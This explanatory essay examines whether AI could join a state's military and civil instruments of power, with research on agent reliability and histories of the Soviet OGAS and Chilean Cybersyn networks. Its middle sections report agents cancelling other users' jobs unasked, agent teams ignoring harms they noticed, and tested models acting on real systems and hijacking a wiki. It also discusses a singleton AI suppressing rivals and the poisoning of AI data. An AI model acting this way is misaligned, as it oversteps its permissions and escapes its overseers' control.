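# The AI-powered state: whether AI can join military and civil power, and what that would mean for strategic stability

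## What is an AI-powered state?

An AI-powered state is one in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems connect the armed forces with diplomacy, intelligence, public information, finance and industry, so that they share data and act together. Suppose a neighbour masses troops on such a state's border. An AI system drafts a single plan for the whole government: which brigades move and where, which of the neighbour's banks lose access to payments, what the ambassador offers, and what ministers tell the public at home and abroad. The plan coordinates these actions by delaying the sanctions until the ambassador's offer has lapsed and sending the brigades along roads where the neighbour's satellites will see them, because the aim is to warn the neighbour.

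Governments already try to join military and civil power through cabinets, liaison officers and meetings. AI might speed up this coordination and take into account more facts at once than any committee can. It can take over a little of the work or nearly all of it, so being AI-powered is a matter of degree.

### The instruments of national power

Strategists use the term "instruments of national power" for the means by which a state pursues its aims. The usual list is diplomatic, informational, military and economic, which American officers remember as DIME. Curtis McGiffin (2025), a retired US Air Force colonel, describes each in *DIMET*. Diplomacy works through negotiation, treaties and alliances. Information covers what a state learns and what it gets foreign audiences to believe, and McGiffin includes cyber operations here. The military instrument includes the threat and use of force,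 exercises, training and the delivery of aid. Economic means include trade deals, loans, sanctions, tariffs and export controls. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Strategy* (2018), noted a longer list from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, MIDFIELD, which adds finance, intelligence, law and development.

On paper, the instruments of national power already work together. The US National War College's *A National Security Strategy Primer* (2018) uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of strategy, which is a set of ideas for using these instruments "in a synchronized and integrated fashion".

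In practice each instrument belongs to a different bureaucracy, with its own records, staff and secrets. *Rethinking Power*, an article from the US Army War College, criticizes DIME for dividing power according to which agency owns each piece, and cites the view of the historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr that power is "an indivisible whole". Even agencies that share an instrument may have little contact with each other. *DIME, not DiME*, a 2018 article in The Strategy Bridge by a teacher at Marine Corps University, describes the several American instruments of informational power as "hardly acquainted". The teacher also noticed that officers who heard "informational power" thought only of military information operations. Sanctions may take months to have an effect, while a brigade can move overnight, so a plan that uses both needs a single timetable.

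Strategists also disagree about who should combine the instruments of power. According to an essay in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, diplomacy should not be listed beside the other three, because its main function is to decide how much of each to use. If that is right, an AI system that drafts the border plan is doing the central work of diplomats, and a foreign ministry may not welcome that.

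*Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), written at RAND Europe for the British defence and foreign ministries, draws the distinction that best explains why a state would still want AI's help. A state's potential for advantage is its raw strengths and weaknesses, while its propensity for advantage is its ability to turn those strengths into results by mobilising government, firms and society. AI may affect both, but an AI-powered state hopes mostly to improve its propensity by better coordinating the army, banks and embassies it already has.

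### Four degrees of integration

The lowest degree is shared data, where ministries and armed forces open their records to a common system and AI cleans, matches and sorts them. In the border crisis, a treasury official could see that the neighbour's army has begun to pay its fuel suppliers early, and a general could see which of those suppliers keep their money abroad. Each still decides separately, as before.

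Decision support means AI that informs or recommends while a person decides. It becomes joint when the recommendation spans several ministries. Black and colleagues at RAND describe how such tools would work at the top of government. The tools first help gather and analyse intelligence, then rank the findings so that leaders are not overloaded. Next they test candidate plans in simulated games against an opponent's likely replies. More advanced tools propose their own plans and replay the same scenario many times, faster than real time, to find out which plans tend to succeed. The researchers think people can remain in charge, because most strategic decisions reward good timing more than speed. They name the response to a possible nuclear attack as an exception.

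Officials who remain in charge may have less control than they seem to. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, point out that AI systems in the US military increasingly determine which data count and how options reach a commander. If software draws up a list of three plans, a minister who picks one still makes a decision, but only among the options the software included.

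Under delegated execution, AI carries out actions within limits that people have set, without approval of each one. Armed forces have reasons to allow this on a small scale. Black and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed combat aircraft in a dogfight, where it must react fast and the enemy will probably jam its link to a human overseer. Delegating across ministries is a larger step. A cabinet might authorise its system to freeze the accounts of any firm that supplies the neighbour's brigades, up to a fixed sum; move patrol drones within the state's own airspace; and release prepared statements to the press. One sighting of a fuel convoy could then trigger financial, military and public actions within minutes, without any official having seen that combination beforehand.

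In the most extreme case, a single AI decides for the state. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), an article for Marine Corps University Press, calls such an AI a singleton. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic could qualify under this definition, but an AI that ran one country among many would not. Ben Zweibelson often uses the term in this global sense, but he also stretches it to cover an AI that takes over central decisions for an organisation or a society, which is the sense that fits an AI-powered state.

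Zweibelson starts from the possibility that AI, once it matches human intelligence, will quickly improve itself far beyond it. It could then make strategy, conduct diplomacy and manage a whole defence department better than any person. No state would want a rival to build such an AI first, so states would race to build it. The winner would hand control to the AI, whereas people kept control of the weapons in the nuclear race. Nuclear deterrence also held partly because the people on both sides shared a human outlook. He asks whether the other nuclear powers would keep to the established balance if one of them put an AI in charge of all its defence and policy. He also expects the first such AI to try to stop any others, and he wonders whether states that suspect a rival of building one would strike first. He considers outcomes ranging from the end of war to the end of humanity.

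Zweibelson readily admits that all this is speculation. He calls the singleton theoretical and places the technologies behind it decades if not centuries away, citing estimates that give human-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance by 2030 and a 90 percent chance by 2100. His picture of AI as good only at narrow tasks is now out of date, which makes his timetable less comforting but does not strengthen his argument. He relies on analogy and thought experiment, and he asserts without showing it that lesser minds could never contain a superintelligence. He also overlooks how a similar problem could arise without superintelligence. A government could hand its decisions to a system that is merely quick and persuasive, out of fear or for convenience, and its rivals would face much the same question about whether the old balance still held.

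Whether an AI-powered state is achievable therefore depends on the degree. Shared data requires engineering, and laws and agencies that permit it. Joint decision support also requires models that can calculate together how an opponent, a market and a public will react. Delegated execution requires leaders to trust a system with actions they cannot easily reverse. Rule by a single AI would require a machine able to govern and a government willing to let it, and progress in AI provides only the machine. One degree does not automatically lead to the next. A state may share data for decades without delegating anything, or it may automate one narrow task between two ministries that otherwise do not share records.

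### Where the idea comes from

The idea of an AI-powered state has no single inventor. An early and remarkably complete version appeared on 28 December 1948, when Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, reviewed the mathematician Norbert Wiener's new book *Cybernetics* in the newspaper *Le Monde*, under a headline about the prospect of a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. Triclot (2010) observes in *La machine à gouverner* that almost no true computers existed at the time. The link between cybernetics and government was older than the review, since the physicist André-Marie Ampère had used the word *cybernétique* in 1834 for the science of government.

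Wiener quotes the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954). Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect information on production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and work out how a situation would probably develop. He then imagined a state apparatus that covered all political decisions, either in one country among many or for the whole planet, and was the best-informed player at every level and the only coordinator of every partial decision. Dubarle doubted that such a state would come soon, because the volume of information was too great and human affairs resemble a game whose rules change during play. He cited the Gallup poll's failure in the 1948 American election. He thought predictions would become stable only if a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the masses, or if people willingly left their decisions to a privileged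 few.

Wiener thought the machine was far too crude to rule anybody, but he feared that a group of people would use it to tighten their control over the rest. The engineer Claude Shannon had suggested that a chess-playing machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations, and Wiener saw planners on both sides of the Cold War already applying game theory to war, economic conflict and propaganda together. He wrote that a sort of governing machine was therefore in operation, in the form of a technique that groups of officials followed mechanically. On that view, a state can operate much like a machine before it has a capable one.

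Most recent writing on the subject starts from the theory of national power. *National Power After AI*, a 2021 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers a framework for how AI changes the ways states produce power. In the same year Maria Constantinescu, of Romania's National Defence University, proposed adding technology to DIME, and McGiffin, who credits her, has since developed the proposal into a doctrine. He argues that technology used to enable the four instruments and is now a fifth, which turns DIME into DIMET. His best example is Taiwan, which makes 90 percent of the world's most advanced microchips and hopes that this dependence would bring the United States to its defence. He reserves the term "technological state" for a country that builds its policy and power on technology, not one that merely buys it.

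McGiffin weakens the case for a fifth instrument by also writing that technology runs through all the others. If so, Taiwan's chips could equally count as economic power. Carr's objection also applies, since another letter in the acronym may only produce another agency that guards its own piece. A technological state in McGiffin's sense could have excellent laboratories but ministries that never communicate with one another. It would not be AI-powered in the sense used here, which depends on the connections between instruments and hardly at all on their number.

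Black and colleagues went through the DIME instruments one at a time. AI might help check that states comply with treaties, but it might also reduce the value of human skill in diplomacy. It could help governments predict the effects of their economic policies, while AI-enabled economic warfare could unsettle world markets. Governments could gain new ways to understand and influence foreign audiences, but may lose control of what people read to private firms and their algorithms. These are informed guesses from a four-week study that used about 200 written sources and some 50 interviews, and the team listed deep uncertainty among its main findings. The researchers wrote less about joining the instruments together. They expect AI to make collaboration easier between government departments, allies and companies, but expect problems where partners adopt or regulate it differently.

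Some of this is already policy. States have begun to bring AI into their military postures, diplomacy and decision-making, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Annett and Giordano read the US Department of War's 2026 AI strategy as deliberately combining military modernisation, economic competitiveness and geopolitical influence. China has a policy of military-civil fusion, under which civil bodies and the armed forces share technology, data and industry.

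### Robotic forces, offsets and strategic stability

Robotic and autonomous systems are uncrewed machines that work in the air, at sea and on land. They range from remotely piloted drones to machines that navigate and choose actions on their own. A person may approve each action ("in the loop"), watch and be able to step in ("on the loop"), or have no role ("out of the loop"). Black and colleagues wrote in 2024 that forces in Ukraine, in Gaza and around the Red Sea were using such machines in unprecedented numbers and with growing autonomy. These systems matter here because they are the part of an armed force that software can command directly, with no soldier to carry out or refuse the order. But a state can own thousands of them without being AI-powered if nothing connects them to its treasury or foreign ministry.

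An offset is an advantage of one kind that makes up for an enemy's advantage of another kind. McGiffin recounts that early in the Cold War the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's advantages in non-nuclear forces, the first of three American offset strategies. A state with few soldiers might hope to do the same with robots, or with coordination, if it can use its smaller resources together while a larger enemy's ministries are still conferring. An offset may not last. Black and colleagues report that experts disagree over whether the first states to adopt military AI will keep their lead or lose it as the technology spreads.

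Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals, especially nuclear-armed ones, feel no pressure to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build new weapons in peacetime (arms-race stability). Both depend heavily on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. When both sides have it, neither gains from a surprise attack or needs to act quickly. A side that doubts its forces would survive has a reason to use them before it loses them. Measures that improve crisis stability can still encourage an arms race. For example, a state that moves its missiles to submarines may feel less pressure to strike first in a crisis, but its rival may respond by building more ships to hunt the submarines.

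AI can disturb this condition through people's beliefs about it, even if those beliefs are wrong. Black and colleagues report that in wargames by RAND and others, crises could escalate rapidly when players feared that AI would give the other side a decisive advantage, such as the ability to launch a first strike, or believed that hostile AI might target the systems that control nuclear weapons. Players in a game risk nothing real, so the results are weak evidence of how leaders would behave.

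## How would AI connect a state's ministries and forces, and where would the links fail?

Suppose a state trades heavily with an island, and a rival's warships begin turning merchant ships away from it. The first reports reach the state in four places. A shipping company calls the foreign ministry. The treasury notices that insurers have stopped quoting prices for the route. The intelligence service has satellite pictures of supply ships leaving the rival's main base, and a frigate on patrol has two destroyers on its radar. A few days later the government wants a combined response, in which the navy escorts some merchant ships, the treasury guarantees cargoes that insurers will not cover, the intelligence service watches for the rival's reply, and the foreign ministry offers the rival a way to back down.

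If AI connects these institutions, it takes eight steps to get from a report to a response. The system puts data in a common form, builds a shared picture of the situation, forecasts what may happen, generates options, weighs them against the state's aims, obtains authority to act, carries out the plan and learns from the result. In a real crisis the steps overlap and repeat, but an early mistake usually affects all the later steps.

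### From first reports to a forecast

Each institution keeps records in its own way. The navy identifies a tanker by a radar track number, the treasury by the company that owns it, and the intelligence service perhaps by a code word. Putting the data in a common form means combining these records into one entry per tanker. Language models can help because they read free text, such as a captain's radio message, as well as tables. The likely failures are ordinary errors, such as merging two ships with similar names, or misreading a local time and placing a tanker inside the blockade a day early. Leading models still make elementary mistakes, according to *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), and one mistake can cause later tasks to fail.

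Secrecy also makes data harder to share. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, expects officials to keep negotiating over access to data as events take unexpected turns. Those negotiations are more difficult when the data are classified. The intelligence service may remove the time and place from a report to protect its source, but without those details the software can't match the report to a ship.

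The shared picture draws on the matched records to show every ministry the same ships, owners and cargoes, ideally with a note of how certain each item is. The American Maven Smart System already does some of this for military commanders. But a shared picture also spreads errors. If the software labels the rival's coastguard cutters as police vessels, every ministry mistakes a blockade for a customs inspection. With four separate pictures, a disagreement might have prompted somebody to check. Which information the software displays also matters, as Annett and Giordano observe of the US military. The rival can also tamper with the picture. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, warn that adversaries may poison the data AI systems depend on.

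Gaps are a particular danger because a model that has no information on who owns a tanker may name an owner anyway. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often this happens. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of all those it fails to get right. In late 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 percent. On the version of the test in use in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79 percent. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was 67, which implies that it got about 12 percent of the questions wrong, more than half of those it failed to answer correctly. A low rate is evidence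 that a model avoids guessing but hardly shows that it has much factual knowledge, since a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, came third with 8 percent.

Forecasting takes in the picture and whatever history seems relevant, and produces probabilities: perhaps a 70 percent chance that the rival lets food ships through within a week, and a 10 percent chance that it fires on an escort. Blockades between well-armed states are rare, so a model has few cases to learn from, and the rival may change its plans when it sees the escorts. In spring 2026 skilled people were still ahead on public forecasting questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a Brier score of 0.084 for the human forecasting community and 0.161 for the best language model. (The score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25.)

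Government officials are a weaker standard than those forecasters. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a survey of some 2,000 national security officials, found them significantly more overconfident than participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting programme, and about as overconfident as members of the public who took the same survey online. The two studies did not compare models and officials on the same questions, so it is still unknown whether a model would beat the officials who do this work now.

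### From options to orders

The system generates a few combined plans from the forecast and a list of what each ministry can do. One plan might be to escort tankers at once and hold back sanctions. Another might be to freeze the accounts of the rival's shipping companies first and send no warships. Some plans will fail because of a detail missing from every database, such as a frigate's broken sonar.

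The wording of the request can matter too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on research and customer service tasks, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Many models were sensitive to the rewording, although they coped well with technical faults such as a tool that failed to respond. A staff officer who asks how to keep the route open may therefore get a different list of plans from one who asks how to prevent its closure.

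Weighing ranks the plans by how well they serve the state's aims. The government wants to keep oil and food flowing, keep its sailors alive, keep the trust of its other partners and avoid a war, and no plan is best for all of these. This step can fail when ministers have never decided how much of one aim they would give up for another, because the system then has no agreed basis for ranking the plans.

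Authorising turns the chosen plan into orders that specify which ships the navy may escort, when it may fire, how much the treasury may guarantee, and when the permission expires. Usually no single minister or commander can both send a frigate to sea and freeze a bank account, so a joint plan needs several signatures or a new law. By the time ministers approve the plan, the information behind it may be out of date. Busy ministers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A partial remedy is to tie each permission to the facts behind it, so that the escort order lapses if, for example, the rival lays mines.

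### Handing the plan to agents

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task: it sends messages, moves money, edits databases and checks the results. In the blockade, agents would turn the authorised plan into payments, sailing orders and diplomatic notes, and keep a log of their actions. Agents are useful for this kind of office work but far from dependable. GPT-6 Astra led a test of business workflows in September 2026 with a score of 69 percent, Artificial Analysis reported. The score is the share of each task's objectives that an agent completes without breaking its rules.

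Each ministry would probably insist on its own agent, but separate agents can accomplish less than a shared one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios with up to five leading models. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator completed work worth 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate agents for each researcher achieved 30 percent when they could message one another and 7 percent when they could not. In the larger teams, many agents never acted. OpenAI's and Qwen's agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, and the runs where they did so usually scored higher. A treasury agent might likewise improve the overall result by cancelling the navy's fuel order, but the navy would be unlikely to accept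 that.

Messages can also arrive without having any effect. When agents placed a group order or booking, one user's special request reached the agent finalising the order or booking in 94 to 99 percent of cases, but that agent had the request in view when it acted in only 47 to 67 percent. Similarly, the foreign ministry's agent could ask for sanctions to wait until talks end on Thursday, and the treasury's agent could freeze the accounts on Wednesday without reading the message. Paliskara and colleagues tried blocking agents from finalising an order while they had unread messages. With the block, 73.1 percent of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 45.5 percent when the task was simply run again.

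Agents that share a goal can still neglect part of it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients brings the average to $1,445. The researchers gave the task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The same model's team did only 3 points worse than the single agent on a second task, a news recommender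 that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation, so a good result on one task does little to predict the result on another.

The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and when they noticed harm they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Statistically, these behaviours account for 84 percent of the average gap on the sepsis task, but they explain the news task less well. Peer review and group chat did not reliably help. A safety lead with the power to change anyone's part, together with written safety goals, worked best. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, but Paliskara and colleagues also got better results from a team lead in the shared-budget setting. For the blockade, this suggests making one official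 or agent responsible for testing the whole plan, with power to stop any ministry's part of it, though few ministries would willingly give an outsider that power.

Copies of one model can also crowd together when they need to spread out. If agents for fifty merchant ships all read the same warning about the northern channel, they might all avoid it and crowd another route. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received a shared warning kept avoiding the better road. No agent averaged less than 60 minutes, while 129 of the 240 human participants did. Giving each agent a different number along with its instructions may help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents made better use of limited services when each agent received a different number than when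 all nine received the same one.

Agents may also act outside the plan. In 2026, models being tested acted on real systems outside the test, and Paliskara and colleagues mention a swarm of agents that hijacked a public wiki. If a navy's agent broke into a port's computers during a blockade, the rival would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

In the last step, learning, the state uses the logs and the outcome to correct its data, improve its forecasts and write new rules. But one blockade is weak evidence of what works. If the rival's ships go home, the cause may have been the sanctions, the escorts or a storm, and each ministry has a reason to credit its own part. Most national security bureaucracies also do not systematically gather data to correct their officials' judgement, according to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Without a record of what officials and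 models predicted, a state cannot tell which of them to trust next time.

### The arithmetic of chained errors

If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed and each works 95 percent of the time, the plan works about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). If each step works 99 percent of the time, the plan works about 90 percent of the time. But each stage of a blockade response contains many smaller actions, and a plan of 100 actions that each work 99 percent of the time succeeds only 37 percent of the time.

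This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them. Real agents can do worse on long tasks because they carry their mistakes forward. Across 23,392 runs, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks grew longer and more complex. Failures also cluster on particular tasks. The same paper cites an older result for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which completed 61 percent of retail tasks on a single try but only 25 percent on every one of eight tries. If failures were independent, the second figure would have been about 2 percent, so the model must have been failing repeatedly on the same hard tasks, where another try helps little.

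Greater capability has not made AI agents reliable. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under identical conditions and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Two years of rapid progress in capability had brought only small gains in overall reliability. They point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The newest models they tested date from mid-2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

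Checking each step can make the whole chain much more reliable. Suppose each of ten steps has a 5 percent error rate, and a second system reviews each step and repairs 80 percent of the errors. The error rate falls to 1 percent, and the chance that all ten steps succeed rises from 60 percent to 90 percent. The benefit may be smaller if the reviewer is a copy of the same model, because it may misread the same radio message in the same way. If it misses half of the errors for this reason but still catches 80 percent of the rest, the error rate falls only to 3 percent, and the chance that all ten steps succeed rises only to 74 percent.

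Different AI models tend to make the same errors, and so do copies of one model. If the errors of n forecasters correlate at r, together they are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of ten agents did no better than one agent alone. Buying models from different companies helps little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models, which makes three of them equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by this formula (the paper gives 1.3).

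Voting has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

Choosing models that differ from one another helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups picked for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten tests. On the test with the largest improvement, they made 4.3 fewer errors per 100 questions but left 5.5 more unanswered. A navy should accept that tradeoff if a person takes up the unanswered questions. A still better check on the tanker would come from another kind of evidence, such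 as a telephone call to its captain, a second satellite, or a simple program that rejects any plan that puts one frigate in two places at once.

### Prediction, judgement and authority

The best-known argument for keeping people in this chain comes from economics. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that AI makes prediction easier and so makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. By prediction they mean filling in missing information from what is already known, and by judgement they mean deciding what each outcome is worth. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. War tends to lack both reliable data and agreed aims, so they conclude that armed forces with more AI will depend more on people.

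In their 2020 essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay sorted tasks by these two conditions. Their categories fit the blockade as follows:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Automation does well: paying claims under the cargo guarantee | Automation is risky: identifying a warship from one faint radar track |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: planning convoys | People do better: deciding whether the island is worth a war |

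If leaders can spell out their judgement in advance, one decision at the top can govern thousands of cases. Otherwise someone, often a junior person close to events, must make a fresh decision for each new prediction.

The argument makes one claim about authority and another about ability, and by late 2026 the one about ability looks too strong. That claim is that machines do not grasp why a prediction matters, though Lindsay left the future open in a Georgia Tech release (2022), asking whether some components of judgement can never be automated. The coordinators in the shared-budget experiment had no table of payoffs, but they inferred which jobs mattered most from what they read about deadlines and consequences. In a related setting, where agents had to merge software changes before a deadline, Paliskara and colleagues found that a single coordinator's ranking matched the ranking by value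 in 97 to 100 percent of pairs. A model that read a cabinet's minutes could probably guess fairly well how ministers would rank the escort plans.

Even if an AI correctly predicts what ministers would choose, the ministers have not made the choice. Sailors may die on the escorts, and voters can remove a minister over the decision. This remains true as models improve, but a government can lose its authority without noticing. In the sepsis experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues gave the agents two incompatible goals. Moving from one agent to nine shifted the balance between those goals by as much as 59 points, though the researchers never told the team to give patients less weight than the single agent did. A cabinet that tells its agents only to protect the sailors and keep trade flowing leaves the ranking of those aims to the software and the way it was set up.

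### Where the work is already orderly

In his 2023 article, Lindsay argues that automation succeeds where institutions have already made a task orderly. A ride-hailing firm can automate routes and bills because it has standard maps and records of past trips, but the driver still has to deal with the crowded street. Lindsay applies Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell's eight conditions that favour machine learning, which include plentiful examples, clear feedback and a task that does not change quickly. Most of these do not hold in war, so he expects the most promising military uses to be in logistics, administration and other tasks that resemble peacetime work.

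In a blockade, rerouting cargo meets most of the conditions for using AI, but a captain's decision about how to respond when a destroyer crosses the ship's bow meets almost none of them. Rerouting is more orderly because trade has produced ship registers, insurance policies and port schedules.

Recent results with agents give Lindsay some support. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on structured customer service tasks and barely any on open-ended research. They suggest that the structure of the customer service tasks may be one reason. Paliskara and colleagues also tested agents in a clinic, where each had to fit an urgent patient into a full calendar and rebook whoever lost a place. A short set of standing instructions, the kind of procedure institutions supply, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for a single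 coordinator.

Results from the same clinic suggest that a capable agent can manage with less order than Lindsay's argument implies. When the researchers scattered each patient's details across several calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol fell only from 96.8 percent to 92.6 as the sole coordinator, while teams of separate agents running on that model fell from 92.8 to 56.9. The scattering made little difference to either arrangement with Opus 5, so the pattern is not universal. Where it holds, disorder does the most harm to the links between agents, which in a government would be the links between ministries.

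Unlike a clinic's patients, a rival in a blockade would try to wreck the plan. Lindsay expects adversaries to corrupt the data that AI systems use and to push a conflict in directions the systems were not trained for. A rival that learned how the state's software recognises a blockade could disguise one by calling it a health inspection, using fishing boats and letting every tenth tanker through.

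## Why did earlier attempts to run a state through one computer network fail?

Two governments tried to manage a national economy through a computer network half a century before language models existed. The Soviet Union planned its network for years but never built it. Chile had part of its network working within months, then lost it in a military coup. Both projects aimed only at the lower degrees of integration, namely shared data and some decision support.

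### OGAS, the Soviet network

Soviet planners, not markets, decided how much steel, coal and cloth each factory should make and who should receive it. This work grows faster than the economy does. A table of how much of each product goes into making every other product has a million entries for 1,000 products and four million for 2,000. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, estimated in 1962 that if planners kept working on paper, their bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things.)

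Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a specialist in military computing, made the first proposal for a national network. He wanted to build a chain of underground computer centres for the armed forces and use their spare peacetime capacity for economic problems. The military refused to mix the two functions on its own facilities, as the historian Vyacheslav Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. Commanders also feared having to share information with civilian planners, and the proposal failed in 1959. Kitov's plan came closer to an AI-powered state than any other Soviet plan, because it would have put military and civil work on the same machines.

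Glushkov's plan was civilian and much larger. Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, tells its history from archives and interviews. The All-State Automated System of Management (OGAS, by its Russian initials) would have had three tiers: one computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other major cities, and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and other economically important sites. They would have communicated in real time over the existing telephone network, and any terminal could have contacted any other. Glushkov also wanted the system to handle electronic payments, as a step towards an economy without money. He estimated that it would cost at least 100 billion roubles, about $850 billion in 2016 dollars, and expected the first fifteen years of investment to return five times as much in savings.

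Americans took such plans seriously. The Central Intelligence Agency reported on a Soviet "unified information network" in 1962, and Arthur Schlesinger Jr, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that an all-out commitment to cybernetics would give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage in production.

Glushkov met his strongest opposition in Moscow. The Central Statistical Administration and the State Planning Committee both feared losing influence, according to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw the plan as a threat to his own ministry. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, considered the plan on 1 October 1970, when the country's two most powerful men, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, were absent. Some accounts say that the Politburo denied the money, but Peters's book, as quoted in Danny Reviews' *How Not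 to Network a Nation*, describes the project as "neither fully rejected nor approved". The next year's Party congress endorsed only local systems, which individual ministries and factories could run themselves. Glushkov kept trying but never got the national network.

Meanwhile, the armed forces had their own networks, and the first Soviet computer networks appeared in the 1950s as part of a missile defence system at Sary Shagan (Goodfellow, 2022, *History of the Internet in Russia*). A missile defence network has one owner, which pays for it, decides its purpose and keeps the data. Its radars and interceptors are also useless unless they are connected. OGAS, by contrast, needed money and records from competing ministries, each of which could carry on without it.

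### Cybersyn, the Chilean network

Salvador Allende, a socialist, became Chile's president in 1970, and by the end of 1971 the state had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Workers sometimes seized factories themselves, so fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the government's list. The governing parties divided management posts equally among themselves, and some workers ignored managers from rival parties. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, CORFO, wrote for help to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to managing companies. The two started Project Cybersyn, whose history Medina (2006) reconstructs in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*.

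Chile had very few computers, and the project could use only one mainframe. But the state telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines, as Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*. These machines send typed messages to each other over a line. The team placed them in factories and linked them to the mainframe in Santiago.

Engineers visited each plant, picked about five figures that mattered, such as the energy or raw materials it used, and set a normal range for each. One measure was the share of employees absent that day, which the team treated as a sign of social unease. Each firm sent its figures once a day. Software discarded those within the normal range and used Bayesian forecasting, which revises a prediction as new data arrive, to judge whether an unusual figure was a blip, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. If it looked serious, the software alerted the firm's manager,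 who had a fixed time to solve the problem before the alert went to the committee for that industry, and then to CORFO's senior managers. Beer thought this delay would protect local freedom.

The daily routine was cruder. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office processed the figures every afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without telling the managers first. Of Beer's other two components, the economic simulator never got past experiments, and officials never used the operations room for its intended purpose.

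The telex machines proved useful in October 1972, when a strike that began with truck owners spread to shopkeepers, bank clerks and professionals and threatened to bring down the government. Flores set up a command centre at CORFO with 20 telex machines, and the network carried some 2,000 messages a day about which roads were blocked, which trucks were available and where fuel was short. One CORFO official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 striking drivers. Hardly any of this work depended on the forecasting software. The government survived, though Allende had to bring three senior officers into the cabinet.

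After the strike, CORFO sent the president a daily report on production and transport. Its data were several days old, but earlier statistics had taken six months to collect. By May 1973 the system included, to some degree, 26.7 percent of the nationalised industries, and these earned half of the sector's revenue. A second truckers' strike followed in August. The network again helped officials find trucks and open roads, but it could not stop opponents from attacking the trucks, and by the middle of the month 20 people had been killed. On 8 September Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew him, and he died. Soldiers tried to understand Cybersyn, gave up and dismantled the room.

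### Was the knowledge out of reach?

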